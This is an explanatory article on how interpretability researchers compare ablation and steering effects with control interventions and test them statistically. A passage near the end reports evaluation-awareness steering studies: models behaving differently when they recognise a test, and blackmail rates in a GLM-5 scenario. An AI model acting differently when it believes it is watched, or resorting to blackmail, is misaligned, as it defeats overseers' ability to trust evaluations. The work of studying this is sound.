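# Testing ablation effects against control interventions in interpretability research

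## Ablation experiments and the question a significance test asks

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes or replaces some of the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, then measures how the output changes. Ablation is a standard tool of interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their behaviour. If a language model stops completing a certain kind of sentence correctly when one small part of it is disabled, that part was probably involved in completing those sentences. How strong this evidence is depends on what would have happened if the researcher had disabled a different part, and researchers often use a test of statistical significance to make that comparison.

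Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, liken ablation to the older lesion studies of neuroscience, where researchers treat the loss of a behaviour after damage to a brain region as a sign that the region helps to produce it. They add that an ablation can reveal whether a network uses a concept but not how.

### What researchers intervene on, and how

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons processes each position separately. The numbers computed in this process are the network's activations.

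The component under study can be a whole layer, one attention head or one neuron. It can also be a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, chosen because an activation's position along it tracks some property, such as the language of the text. A sparse autoencoder feature is one such direction. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

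Disabling a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value matters. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on a different prompt. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Louvre is in", save a head's activation, and insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If "Rome" then becomes a less likely continuation, the head carries information that differs between the two prompts. Replacing the activation of a head that only registers that the text is English would not have this effect, because both prompts are in English.

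For a direction, the usual operation is projection. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length one along the direction, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h · v) v

where h · v is the amount of h that lies along v. The rest of the vector stays as it was. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses a variant that subtracts the average activation μ before measuring the amount, giving h − ((h − μ) · v) v. The first formula leaves nothing along v and the second leaves the average amount, so they stand to each other as zero ablation stands to mean ablation.

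Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of removing something from them. It replaces h with h + c v, where the size of c sets the strength of the push and its sign sets whether the push is along v or against it.

Even a simple ablation can remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, each layer mixes the outputs of its heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that set a head-sized block of numbers to zero after this mixing. This removed part of the heads' combined output instead of isolating one head. No later statistical test would have caught the error, although the effects the code gave for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with those from the corrected code (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

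### The effect on one prompt

The effect of an intervention on a prompt is a subtraction:

effect = behaviour measure without the intervention − behaviour measure with it

Both runs use the same prompt, and a positive effect means a drop. Averaging over prompts gives the intervention's mean effect.

The simplest measure of behaviour is accuracy. On a single prompt the answer is right or wrong, so the effect can only be 1, 0 or −1, and it is 0 if ablation makes the model much less sure of a correct answer but doesn't change it. Accuracy can also miss changes at its floor and ceiling. Log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, is a finer measure. If ablation lowers it from −0.5 to −1.4, the effect is 0.9 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and the probability of the correct answer has fallen from about 61% to about 25%.

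A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". A component that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They find probabilities misleading because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

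For longer outputs, researchers usually count how often a behaviour occurs. Srivastav, for example, measures the share of Chinese characters in a model's output.

### Why a drop alone proves little

A network's later layers are trained on the activations that earlier components normally produce, so replacing those activations with other values can impair the later layers' processing, whatever the altered component's function. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value does harm. It can delete information that the later layers need, or it can "spoof" them by supplying misleading information or a combination of activations unlike any from training.

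To measure the second kind of harm, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that damages the model's performance least. Like zero, that constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero ablation cannot be due to missing information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

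Almost any disturbance can do some damage, so researchers compare the target intervention, which acts on the component they make a claim about, with a control intervention. The control is the same kind of intervention on something the claim does not concern, often picked at random. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, by how well they matched a database of known links between genes. The test measured how well the model's attention patterns predict which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating the 20 top-ranked heads moved the score from 0.704 to 0.703, a change well within chance. Ablating 20 random heads moved it to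 0.697, with a p-value below one in a hundred million. A researcher who had started with a hypothesis about what those 20 random heads do would have had a highly significant drop to report and no reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Steering has the same problem. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stories while they pushed its activations along a direction associated with events that change relations between characters. At one of the higher strengths, pushing against the direction cut the share of such events by 24.36 percentage points, from a starting share of about 39%. Pushing equally hard along a random direction cut it by 6.58 points, roughly a quarter as much.

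Random disturbances are not always harmful, though. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction it had linked to an unusual type of response, and the number of such responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one set of test items and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each set but left the counts nearly unchanged, at 19 and 23.

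Breaking a behaviour is easier than producing a particular new one. In a robot-control model described in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), activations copied from one task made the robot carry out that task in a scene set up for another. A random direction of the same size disrupted the robot's behaviour but never got it to do the first task above chance level. Srivastav likewise used steering to get Chinese output from English prompts. The share of Chinese output reached 0.994 in one layer, compared with 0.027 for random directions of equal size. An ablation study that reports only a drop in performance therefore needs controls more than a study that produces a specific new behaviour.

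### Null hypothesis, p-value, standard error and confidence interval

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject. Here it could be that the intervention has no effect on average. That hypothesis is easy to reject for ablation, since even ablating random heads was enough to do so in Kendiukhov's work. A more demanding null hypothesis is that the target is no different from a random control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) presents this as a sceptical reviewer's question, whether removing a concept's direction does damage because of that direction or because removing any direction would. To answer it, the researchers tried ten random directions for each concept and model.

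The choice of null hypothesis also matters outside ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It collects cases where interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Some of these findings are large compared with chance but not compared with what a random network yields. A test with the wrong null hypothesis can therefore be performed correctly and still not answer the research question.

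A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also assumes everything else behind the test, including how the researchers sampled the data and which analyses they chose to report. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions were true, but it does not identify which of them is false.

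The drop of 6.58 points under Jung and colleagues' random direction had a p-value of 0.0072. If that direction made no difference to the stories, and the other assumptions held, a change at least as large, whether a drop or a rise, would occur in about 7 of every 1,000 repetitions. This does not mean there is a 0.7% probability that the direction makes no difference. That mistake is common even among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, from students to researchers. A small p-value also does not mean a large effect, as Kendiukhov's p-value of one in a hundred million was for a fall of 0.007.

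The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the researcher repeated the study with a fresh sample of the same size. For n independent observations, it is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. Quadrupling the number of observations therefore halves the standard error.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies if its assumptions held. Equivalently, it contains the effect sizes that a test at the usual 5% threshold would not reject. Huang selected five attention heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to matter for copying a word from earlier in the text. On 100 prompts not used to select them, their mean effect was 0.412 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

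### Prompts and controls as separate sources of chance

All these quantities refer to repetitions of an experiment that might have come out differently. The variation comes from the researcher's sampling, because the network itself has no randomness. As Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the same prompt with the same intervention gives the same output. Studies that let a model generate text at random add some variation. Jung and colleagues, for example, used one prompt throughout their experiment, with 100 random seeds in place of different prompts. Asiaee accordingly writes an intervention result as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions, and changing either changes the claim.

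A comparison with random controls has two sources of random variation, the choice of prompts and the choice of controls. Other prompts would have given different effects for the same target and controls. Other control draws, where each draw is one control intervention sampled from the set of possible ones, would have given different control effects to compare with the target's effect on the same prompts.

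In Huang's results, the interval from 0.353 to 0.474 describes uncertainty over prompts. For the controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 90% of them had mean effects between −0.033 and 0.113. This second range describes how much heads differ from one another, so it is not a confidence interval. More prompts would narrow the first range but leave the second about as wide, because the heads would still differ.

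Studies often sample one source of variation well and the other hardly at all. Jung and colleagues generated 100 stories per condition but used a single random direction, which they call a limited control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeated its comparison with five random directions. One standardised effect averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five. Five directions is a small sample, but such a narrow range makes it unlikely that the result depended on which random direction was chosen.

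An invented example gives the distinction some numbers. Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head helps a model to answer factual questions. The researcher ablates this target head on 8 prompts and measures effects in nats of log-probability. As controls, the researcher picks 10 other heads at random and ablates them one at a time on the same 8 prompts. This yields 80 control effects, which fit in a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each control. Averaging across each row gives the bottom line of this table:

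| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Average effect of the 10 controls | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Averaging down each column of the same grid gives every control its own mean over the 8 prompts, here in order of size:

| Control | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean |
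|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Both tables summarise the same 80 numbers, so the overall control mean is 0.25 in each. The target looks strong in the first table, where it does more damage than the average control on every prompt except the sixth. But the second table shows that control J, a head picked at random, has a mean effect of 0.85, compared with the target's 0.70. This isn't visible in the first table because each row averages J with the nine other controls. The researcher can use the first table to assess whether the target would again beat the average of these ten controls on 8 new prompts. But judging whether the target stands out among the model's heads requires the second table, where the sample is 10 control draws, however many prompts each ran on.

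## Choosing control interventions

A control intervention shares some properties with the target intervention and differs in others. If the target has a clearly larger effect, the shared properties can't explain the difference. Suppose a researcher steers a model along a direction for politeness and, as a control, along a random direction at the same strength and in the same layer. If only the politeness direction makes the model more polite, neither the strength nor the layer can be the reason. But the two directions also differ in ways unrelated to politeness. For example, only the politeness direction came from the model's activations on real text.

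The choice of control determines which rival explanation the experiment tests. The controls below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, though the order can change between models. Nearly all of them change the intervention and keep the network the same, but a researcher can also repeat the target intervention in a network with random weights.

### No intervention

The simplest comparison is with the unmodified model. This comparison is part of the definition of an effect, and it rules out the possibility that the behaviour was just as rare or common before the intervention. If the model samples its text randomly, the researcher also has to account for chance, which is why Jung and colleagues generated their steered and unsteered stories from the same 100 random seeds.

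A useful control is a sham intervention, in which the researcher runs all the intervention code but leaves the activations unchanged, for instance by adding a vector of zeros. The output should be identical to the unmodified model's. If it isn't, the code itself is changing the model's computation.

Neither comparison touches the main rival explanation, that any disturbance of this kind would have had the same effect.

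### Random components and components from the same layer

Researchers can test that explanation for an attention head, a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature by ablating randomly chosen components of the same type with the same replacement method. If the target is a set of components, each control set must be the same size. Huang compared five heads with random sets of five, and Kendiukhov compared 20 with 20. These controls show whether ablating the target does more damage than ablating a typical component.

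Ablating a feature may have a larger effect than ablating its controls only because of where the feature sits in the network. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles", and measured how far that word's logit fell. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the average fall was 13 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first quarter for one family of autoencoders, and 30 times as large for another. If a researcher compared a late feature with similar features from all over the network, its effect would look unusually large because of its depth alone.

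Drawing controls from the target's own layer ensures that a difference between their effects isn't due to a difference in layer. When the target is a set of heads spread over several layers, each control set has the same number of heads in each layer as the target set. Matching by layer reduces the number of possible controls. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a single target head has only 11 possible controls.

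Even within a layer, components differ in how much their outputs vary across prompts. Some heads produce nearly the same output on every prompt, so replacing that output with its average changes almost nothing. If most of the controls are like this, ablating the target can have a larger effect than ablating them just because the target's output varies.

### Random directions of equal length

For steering, the usual control is a random vector of the same length as the target vector. The researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution, then rescales the result to match the target's length. If the target vector has a larger effect than the random one, the length of the vector alone doesn't explain the effect.

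In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the target. Let v be the target direction and r the random one, both of length one, in a space of d dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is r · v, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squares of r's coordinates add up to 1 and all coordinates have the same distribution, so the average square of each is 1/d. The researcher is free to use v as one of the coordinate axes, so the average square of r · v is 1/d as well, and its typical size is

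1/√d

Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction r and the tested direction v is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, in magnitude. Pushing an activation 10 units along r therefore typically moves it about 0.16 units along v. Fewer than one in a billion random directions would have a cosine with v of 0.1 or more in magnitude.

A random direction is a weak control for ablating a direction computed from real activations. It barely overlaps the target direction, which seems desirable in a control, but it barely overlaps any other particular direction either. A network's activations on real text vary much more along some directions than along others, and its later layers learned to use that variation. Suppose that only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions matter for a behaviour. A random direction then has about √(100/4096), or 16%, of its length in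 those dimensions, while a direction computed from real activations could have most of its length there, whatever it stands for. Ablating that direction could therefore have a larger effect than ablating any of the random ones, even if it has nothing to do with the concept that the researcher named it after.

However, steering along a random direction can also change the measured outcome. Jung and colleagues took a random vector, removed its small component along their target direction, and used it at all six steering strengths. It lowered the share of relation-changing events in their stories by 6.58 percentage points at the second-highest strength and 7.81 at the highest (95% interval 2.66 to 12.85). Garbled text is an unlikely cause, because in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, none of the randomly steered stories broke down into repetition or nonsense. Since they tested only one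 random direction, we can't tell whether most random directions would lower the share or only this one.

The drop also made the effect of pushing along the target direction look larger and the effect of pushing against it look smaller. At the second-highest strength, pushing along the target direction raised the share by 17.13 points compared with no steering, but by 23.70 points compared with the random direction. Pushing against it lowered the share by 24.36 points compared with no steering, but by 17.78 points compared with the random direction. At half that strength, pushing along the target direction had no significant effect compared with no steering (3.60 points, p = 0.153), but did differ significantly from the random direction. An advantage over a control can arise because the control moved the outcome the opposite way, so a study should also report how far the control moved it from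 the unmodified model.

Researchers can check for general damage by pushing both ways along the target direction. General damage should change the outcome in the same way under both pushes, whereas an effect tied to the direction's meaning should reverse. In Jung and colleagues' pilot, the language model Gemma failed this check. At one strength, the share of relation-changing events fell by 11.68 points under a push along the direction and by 13.88 points under a push against it. The push along the direction caused 22 of 30 stories to degenerate, and the push against it caused 29 of 30 to do so.

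If the researcher removes a direction instead of adding one, giving the control vector the same length does not make the changes equal in size. Projection changes an activation h only by the amount of h that lies along v. For a random direction in d dimensions, this is typically the length of h divided by √d. An activation of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions would lose only about 1 unit along a random direction. If it had 10 units along the target direction, the target ablation would make a change ten times as large as the control. The researcher can correct this by subtracting the target's amount along the random direction, which replaces h with

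h − (h · v) r

or by choosing control directions along which the activations are about as large as they are along the target.

### Features of equal activation strength

A sparse autoencoder provides many control directions that come from the model's own activations. To ablate a feature, Cho and colleagues subtracted f w from the activation, where w is the feature's direction and f is how strongly the feature is active at that point in the text. Ablating a strongly active feature therefore subtracts a large vector, which could do damage whatever the feature represents.

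To rule this out, they compared each single-word feature with five controls from the same autoencoder. They chose the controls at random from features that did not respond to a single word and whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. They ablated the single-word feature and its controls at the same positions in the text and measured the effect on the logit of the same word.

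The control interventions had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a single-word feature lowered the word's logit by a median of 0.374, compared with 0.001 for the controls. In the six other combinations of model and autoencoder tested at every layer, the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.027 for single-word features and at most about 0.0004 for the controls. Across all seven combinations, ablating single-word features had a significantly larger effect than the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for multiple tests.

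A random feature with the same average strength when active is a weaker control than it sounds. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most text, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. The random feature may be inactive where the tested feature is active, so matching on average strength doesn't guarantee subtractions of equal size. There is also no particular reason to expect a random feature to affect the word being studied.

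Cho and colleagues also ran a more demanding comparison. They had found their single-word features by looking for directions close to a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Removing any feature that points roughly towards a word's embedding might lower that word's logit. So for each target, they used as controls the five features that pointed most closely towards the same embedding but were not single-word features.

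These controls had effects of their own. In the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Cho and colleagues examined, the controls' average effect was between 35% and 69% of the targets'. In one of five Gemma-2-2B layers, targets and controls did the same small amount of damage. The targets did significantly more damage in the other eight layers across the two models, but the comparison there was not quite fair because the controls were less aligned with the embedding, with a typical gap in cosine of 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama.

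For Gemma, 315 controls had a cosine with the word's embedding within 0.02 of their target's. Ablating them had a median effect of almost zero, compared with a drop of 0.003 for the targets, so closeness to the embedding does not explain the targets' effect in Gemma. For Llama, the typical target had no control that close in any of the four layers, because nearly every feature that points so strongly towards one word's embedding is a single-word feature. When nearly every component with a property is the kind being tested, there may be none left to use as controls.

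### Directions from shuffled labels

Researchers often build steering directions by comparing a model's activations on contrasting examples. In contrastive activation addition, they take many questions, each with one answer that shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and one that does not. For each question, they subtract the model's activation on the second answer from its activation on the first. They then average these differences to get the steering direction.

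To build a shuffled-label control, the researcher repeats the whole procedure but randomly chooses, for each question, which answer to subtract from the other, then rescales the result to the length of the target vector. The control comes from the same model, layer, texts and extraction method, and lacks only the consistent contrast between the two answers. If the target vector has a larger effect than the control, the effect is not a by-product of the texts or the method.

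In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared this control with two others across seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj computed each direction from between 204 and 900 questions, then used a second set of questions to choose the layer and steering strength. This gave 109 fixed settings, which Raj tested on a third set of questions. Raj measured each behaviour as the probability the model gave to the answer showing it, divided by the total probability of the question's two answers.

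Steering moved this probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. For each setting, Raj drew 20 random directions of equal length and 20 shuffled-label directions. Neither kind had much effect on average. In every model, the mean gain was between −0.001 and 0.004 for the random directions and between −0.011 and 0.009 for the shuffled-label ones.

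But an average near zero can result from large effects of opposite sign, and shuffled-label directions are likely to have them. Each question's difference vector is the sum of a part m, which all questions share, and a part specific to that question. When the signs are flipped at random and the vectors averaged over N questions, both parts mostly cancel, and what remains of each shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Rescaling the average to full length then magnifies both remainders equally.

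As a result, the share of the target direction in a shuffled direction depends on how large m is compared with the peculiar parts, and hardly at all on the number of questions. If m is a third as long as the peculiar parts, and they are scattered over many dimensions, the cosine between a shuffled direction and the target typically has a magnitude of about 0.3, roughly 20 times the figure for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine is as often negative as positive, so some shuffled directions steer weakly towards the behaviour and others away from it.

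Such a draw can outperform the target because it contains part of the target. Flipping exactly half of the questions would avoid this because the shared parts would cancel completely.

### Directions matched for disruption on unrelated prompts

Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj's third control therefore matches the disturbance instead of the length. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with steering, q:

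Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero if steering leaves every probability unchanged, and it becomes large if steering makes likely tokens unlikely.

For each target behaviour, Raj measured the average divergence that steering caused on 48 prompts, eight from each of the six other behaviours. Raj then adjusted the strength of each random direction until it caused the same divergence on those prompts, to within 10%. A random direction that had little effect at the target direction's length could therefore be scaled up. If the target direction still affects the target behaviour more than the random directions do, its larger effect does not come from disrupting the model more overall.

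The prompts used for this matching have to be unrelated to the target behaviour. On prompts that test the behaviour, part of the change in the model's output is the effect under study, so matching on that change would remove some of what the researcher wants to compare. Matching can also fail because some directions do not reach the required divergence. Raj found a suitable strength for 94.7% of the controls overall, but only 82.0% in Mistral.

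The disruption-matched directions had mean gains between 0.000 and 0.014, so they too did little on average. To compare individual settings, Raj counted how often the target's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which means beating all of them or all but one:

| Model | Settings | Mean gain of target | Beats random directions of equal length | Beats shuffled-label directions | Beats directions of equal disruption |
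|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23 | 0.168 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 0.088 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral | 30 | 0.163 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 0.081 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| All | 109 | 0.124 | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

Raj treats these percentages as descriptive, because 20 draws give only a rough estimate of the largest control effects. Still, the choice of control matters. In Llama 3.1, the target beat random directions of equal length in nine out of ten settings, but it beat shuffled-label directions in little more than half. Using only random directions would have made the results look much stronger. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in three of the models, and equal disruption was the hardest in Llama 2.

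Some of the shuffled directions that outperformed the targets probably did so because they contained part of the target, so these cases don't show that the target directions are meaningless. The averages strongly favour the targets under all three controls. None of the three controls rules out the possibility that a direction with some other consistent meaning would have worked as well.

### Directions from unrelated text

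To test this, a researcher can build control directions from pairs of texts that differ consistently in something irrelevant to the claim, keeping the extraction method and the length the same. Like the target direction, and unlike directions built from shuffled labels, each of these controls represents a real contrast in the text.

Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, showed the need for such controls. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass safety evaluations without being safe. Researchers can look for this by steering the model away from representing its situation as a test and checking whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports such experiments. According to a passage quoted in Ivanov's LessWrong thread *igor ivanov's shortform*, suppressing one vector, built from the contrast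 between testing and ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and the random controls had substantially smaller effects on both measures.

Only one target vector, the testing-versus-conversation vector, clearly stood out from the controls. It may capture something that the other vectors miss. But the same result could occur if the vectors' effects varied for unrelated reasons and this one happened to have the largest effect. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher needs to know how much the effects of directions with irrelevant meanings vary.

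A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, the controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or AI safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom". The resulting vector reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built by contrasting evaluation with real use.

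The book vector's effect also reversed with its sign. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and frequent remarks that the situation was a test. The vector would therefore have passed the check of steering in both directions. That check rules out general damage to the model, but not an unintended influence on the behaviour.

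If this account is accurate, the size of the effect in GLM-5 was not evidence that the evaluation vector worked by changing the model's view of whether it was being tested. The same may not be true of Claude Opus 4.6, where the random controls had smaller effects. But it would still mean that small effects from random controls are not enough to establish whether a vector works this way.

The book vector may be strong because it comes from a single pair of sentences. The difference between the activations on two sentences reflects everything that differs between them, including side associations of the changed word. Raj's averages over hundreds of questions would cancel many of these incidental differences. Whatever the reason, a researcher who uses unrelated text for controls needs many different pairs, since any one pair may happen to influence the behaviour.

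### Directions for a competing target

A direction that outperforms controls derived from unrelated text may still be less specific than its name suggests. For example, a direction named for one kind of moral reasoning might make the model reason morally in general. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu, 2026) tests for this by using a control vector built the same way for a competing ethical framework.

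Xu built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. If each vector controlled its own framework, steering with it should raise that framework's score more than the rival's. Instead, both vectors moved both scores similarly, and neither favored its own framework by the margin Xu counted as useful. Prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, so the models could tell them apart.

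The two vectors pointed in largely the same direction, which Xu interprets as representing a request to apply some ethical framework. Random directions would not have revealed this overlap, because they lack the shared component and both vectors could easily have had larger effects than they did. The same method did separate the vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone, which overlap much less, so it does not inevitably produce interchangeable vectors.

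A rival direction is the most demanding of the direction controls, but only if it is close enough to the target. Otherwise, the comparison is hardly stricter than one with unrelated text. Raj's study gives some idea of how much neighbouring directions can change a behaviour. Raj steered with each behaviour's direction and measured the six other behaviours. The average absolute change was about 0.036 in the layers where it was largest and between 0.006 and 0.016 elsewhere. These changes are smaller than the average gain of 0.124 on the intended behaviours, though the steering strengths differed.

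### The same intervention on other questions

Sometimes the rival explanation is about how the researcher measures the behaviour, and the best control is then to keep the intervention and change the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept's vector to a model's activations and tested whether the model could report the concept. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether it notices anything unusual, the vector may just have made it more likely to say "yes".

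To check whether the vectors from its main experiments made the model, Claude Opus 4.1, more likely to answer "yes" in general, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions that the model normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not increase. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at the strength used in the main experiments.

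A random direction would have been a worse control here. If concept vectors in general made "yes" more likely and random directions did not, the concept vectors would still have outscored the random ones, and this bias would have looked like awareness of the concept.

### Common faults in the choice of controls

Using a single control draw is probably the easiest mistake to make, since one random direction seems as good as another. In the invented example, comparing the target with control A alone would have shown the target's effect to be stronger by 0.75, while comparing it with control J alone would have shown it to be slightly weaker than the control's.

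If a target intervention changes activations more than its control does, the difference in size alone can determine the result. Raw steering vectors vary in length, and Raj found that their lengths differed between behaviours as well as between layers. A researcher who compares a raw target vector with a random vector of length one is therefore mostly comparing a large change with a small one. Using vectors of equal length is not enough when target and control are in different layers, because activations also differ in size from layer to layer. A vector of length 5 is 25% as long as an activation of length 20, but only 2.5% as long as an activation of length 200. The safest practice is to measure the length of the difference between the activation before and after each intervention, and to report it relative to the activation's own length for both target and controls.

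The target can also end up among the controls. Suppose a researcher studies five heads in GPT-2 small and draws random sets of five from all 144 heads. About 16% of these sets will contain at least one target head, which raises the controls' average effect and makes the target look less exceptional than it is. Near-copies of the target cause the same problem and are harder to spot. Cho and colleagues kept every feature they had identified as a single-word feature out of the control pool, not only the one under test.

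The rule for excluding controls has to be fixed in advance, and it must not depend on the controls' effects. If researchers can remove a control for having a large effect, they can make almost any target stand out from the controls that remain. In the invented example, a researcher therefore should not drop control J because its large effect suggests that it is part of the same mechanism as the target, even though it may be.

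## Using t-tests to compare a target with its controls

Researchers often use a t-test to compare the target with its controls. They divide an average by an estimate of its standard error to get t, then calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would put t at least that far from zero. Deciding what to count as one observation is harder than the arithmetic, and it can change the result. In the invented example with one target head and ten controls, the p-value can be below 0.001 or as high as 0.16, depending on that decision.

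### The target's effect against zero

The one-sample t-test compares the mean of a sample with a fixed number μ₀. For n effects with mean x̄ and standard deviation s,

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

For an ablation, μ₀ is usually zero, and the null hypothesis is that the intervention has no effect on average. If that is true, t follows a bell-shaped curve whose exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, n − 1. The n deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely.

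The curve comes from *The Probable Error of a Mean* (Student, 1908). Student was the pseudonym of William Sealy Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and often had only a short series of experiments (Zabell, 2008, *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*). At the time, researchers usually treated s as the true standard deviation and used the normal curve. But s is itself uncertain in a small sample, so extreme values of t are more common than the normal curve implies. In one case with ten observations, Student found that the normal curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 when the real odds were about 550 to 1.

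In the example, the target's eight effects have a mean of 0.70. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 1.48, so s = √(1.48/7) = 0.460 and the standard error is 0.460/√8 = 0.1626. This gives

t = 0.70/0.1626 = 4.31

with 7 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.004. The normal curve would have given 0.00002. The 95% interval for the mean effect runs from 0.32 to 1.08 nats.

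The test assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the kind the claim covers, and that the effects are roughly normally distributed. If both assumptions hold, the researcher can conclude that ablating this head lowers the log-probability of correct answers on average. But the calculation includes no control, so ablating any other head might do the same.

### Pairing the target with its controls by prompt

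To bring in the controls, the researcher can subtract the controls' average effect from the target's effect on each prompt, and run a one-sample test on the differences. This is the paired t-test. As the textbook by Navarro and Foxcroft points out, it is the same calculation with differences in place of raw scores:

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n)

Here d̄ is the mean difference and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The test again has n − 1 degrees of freedom. Only the differences need to be independent and roughly normal, so the target's effects can vary much more than the controls'.

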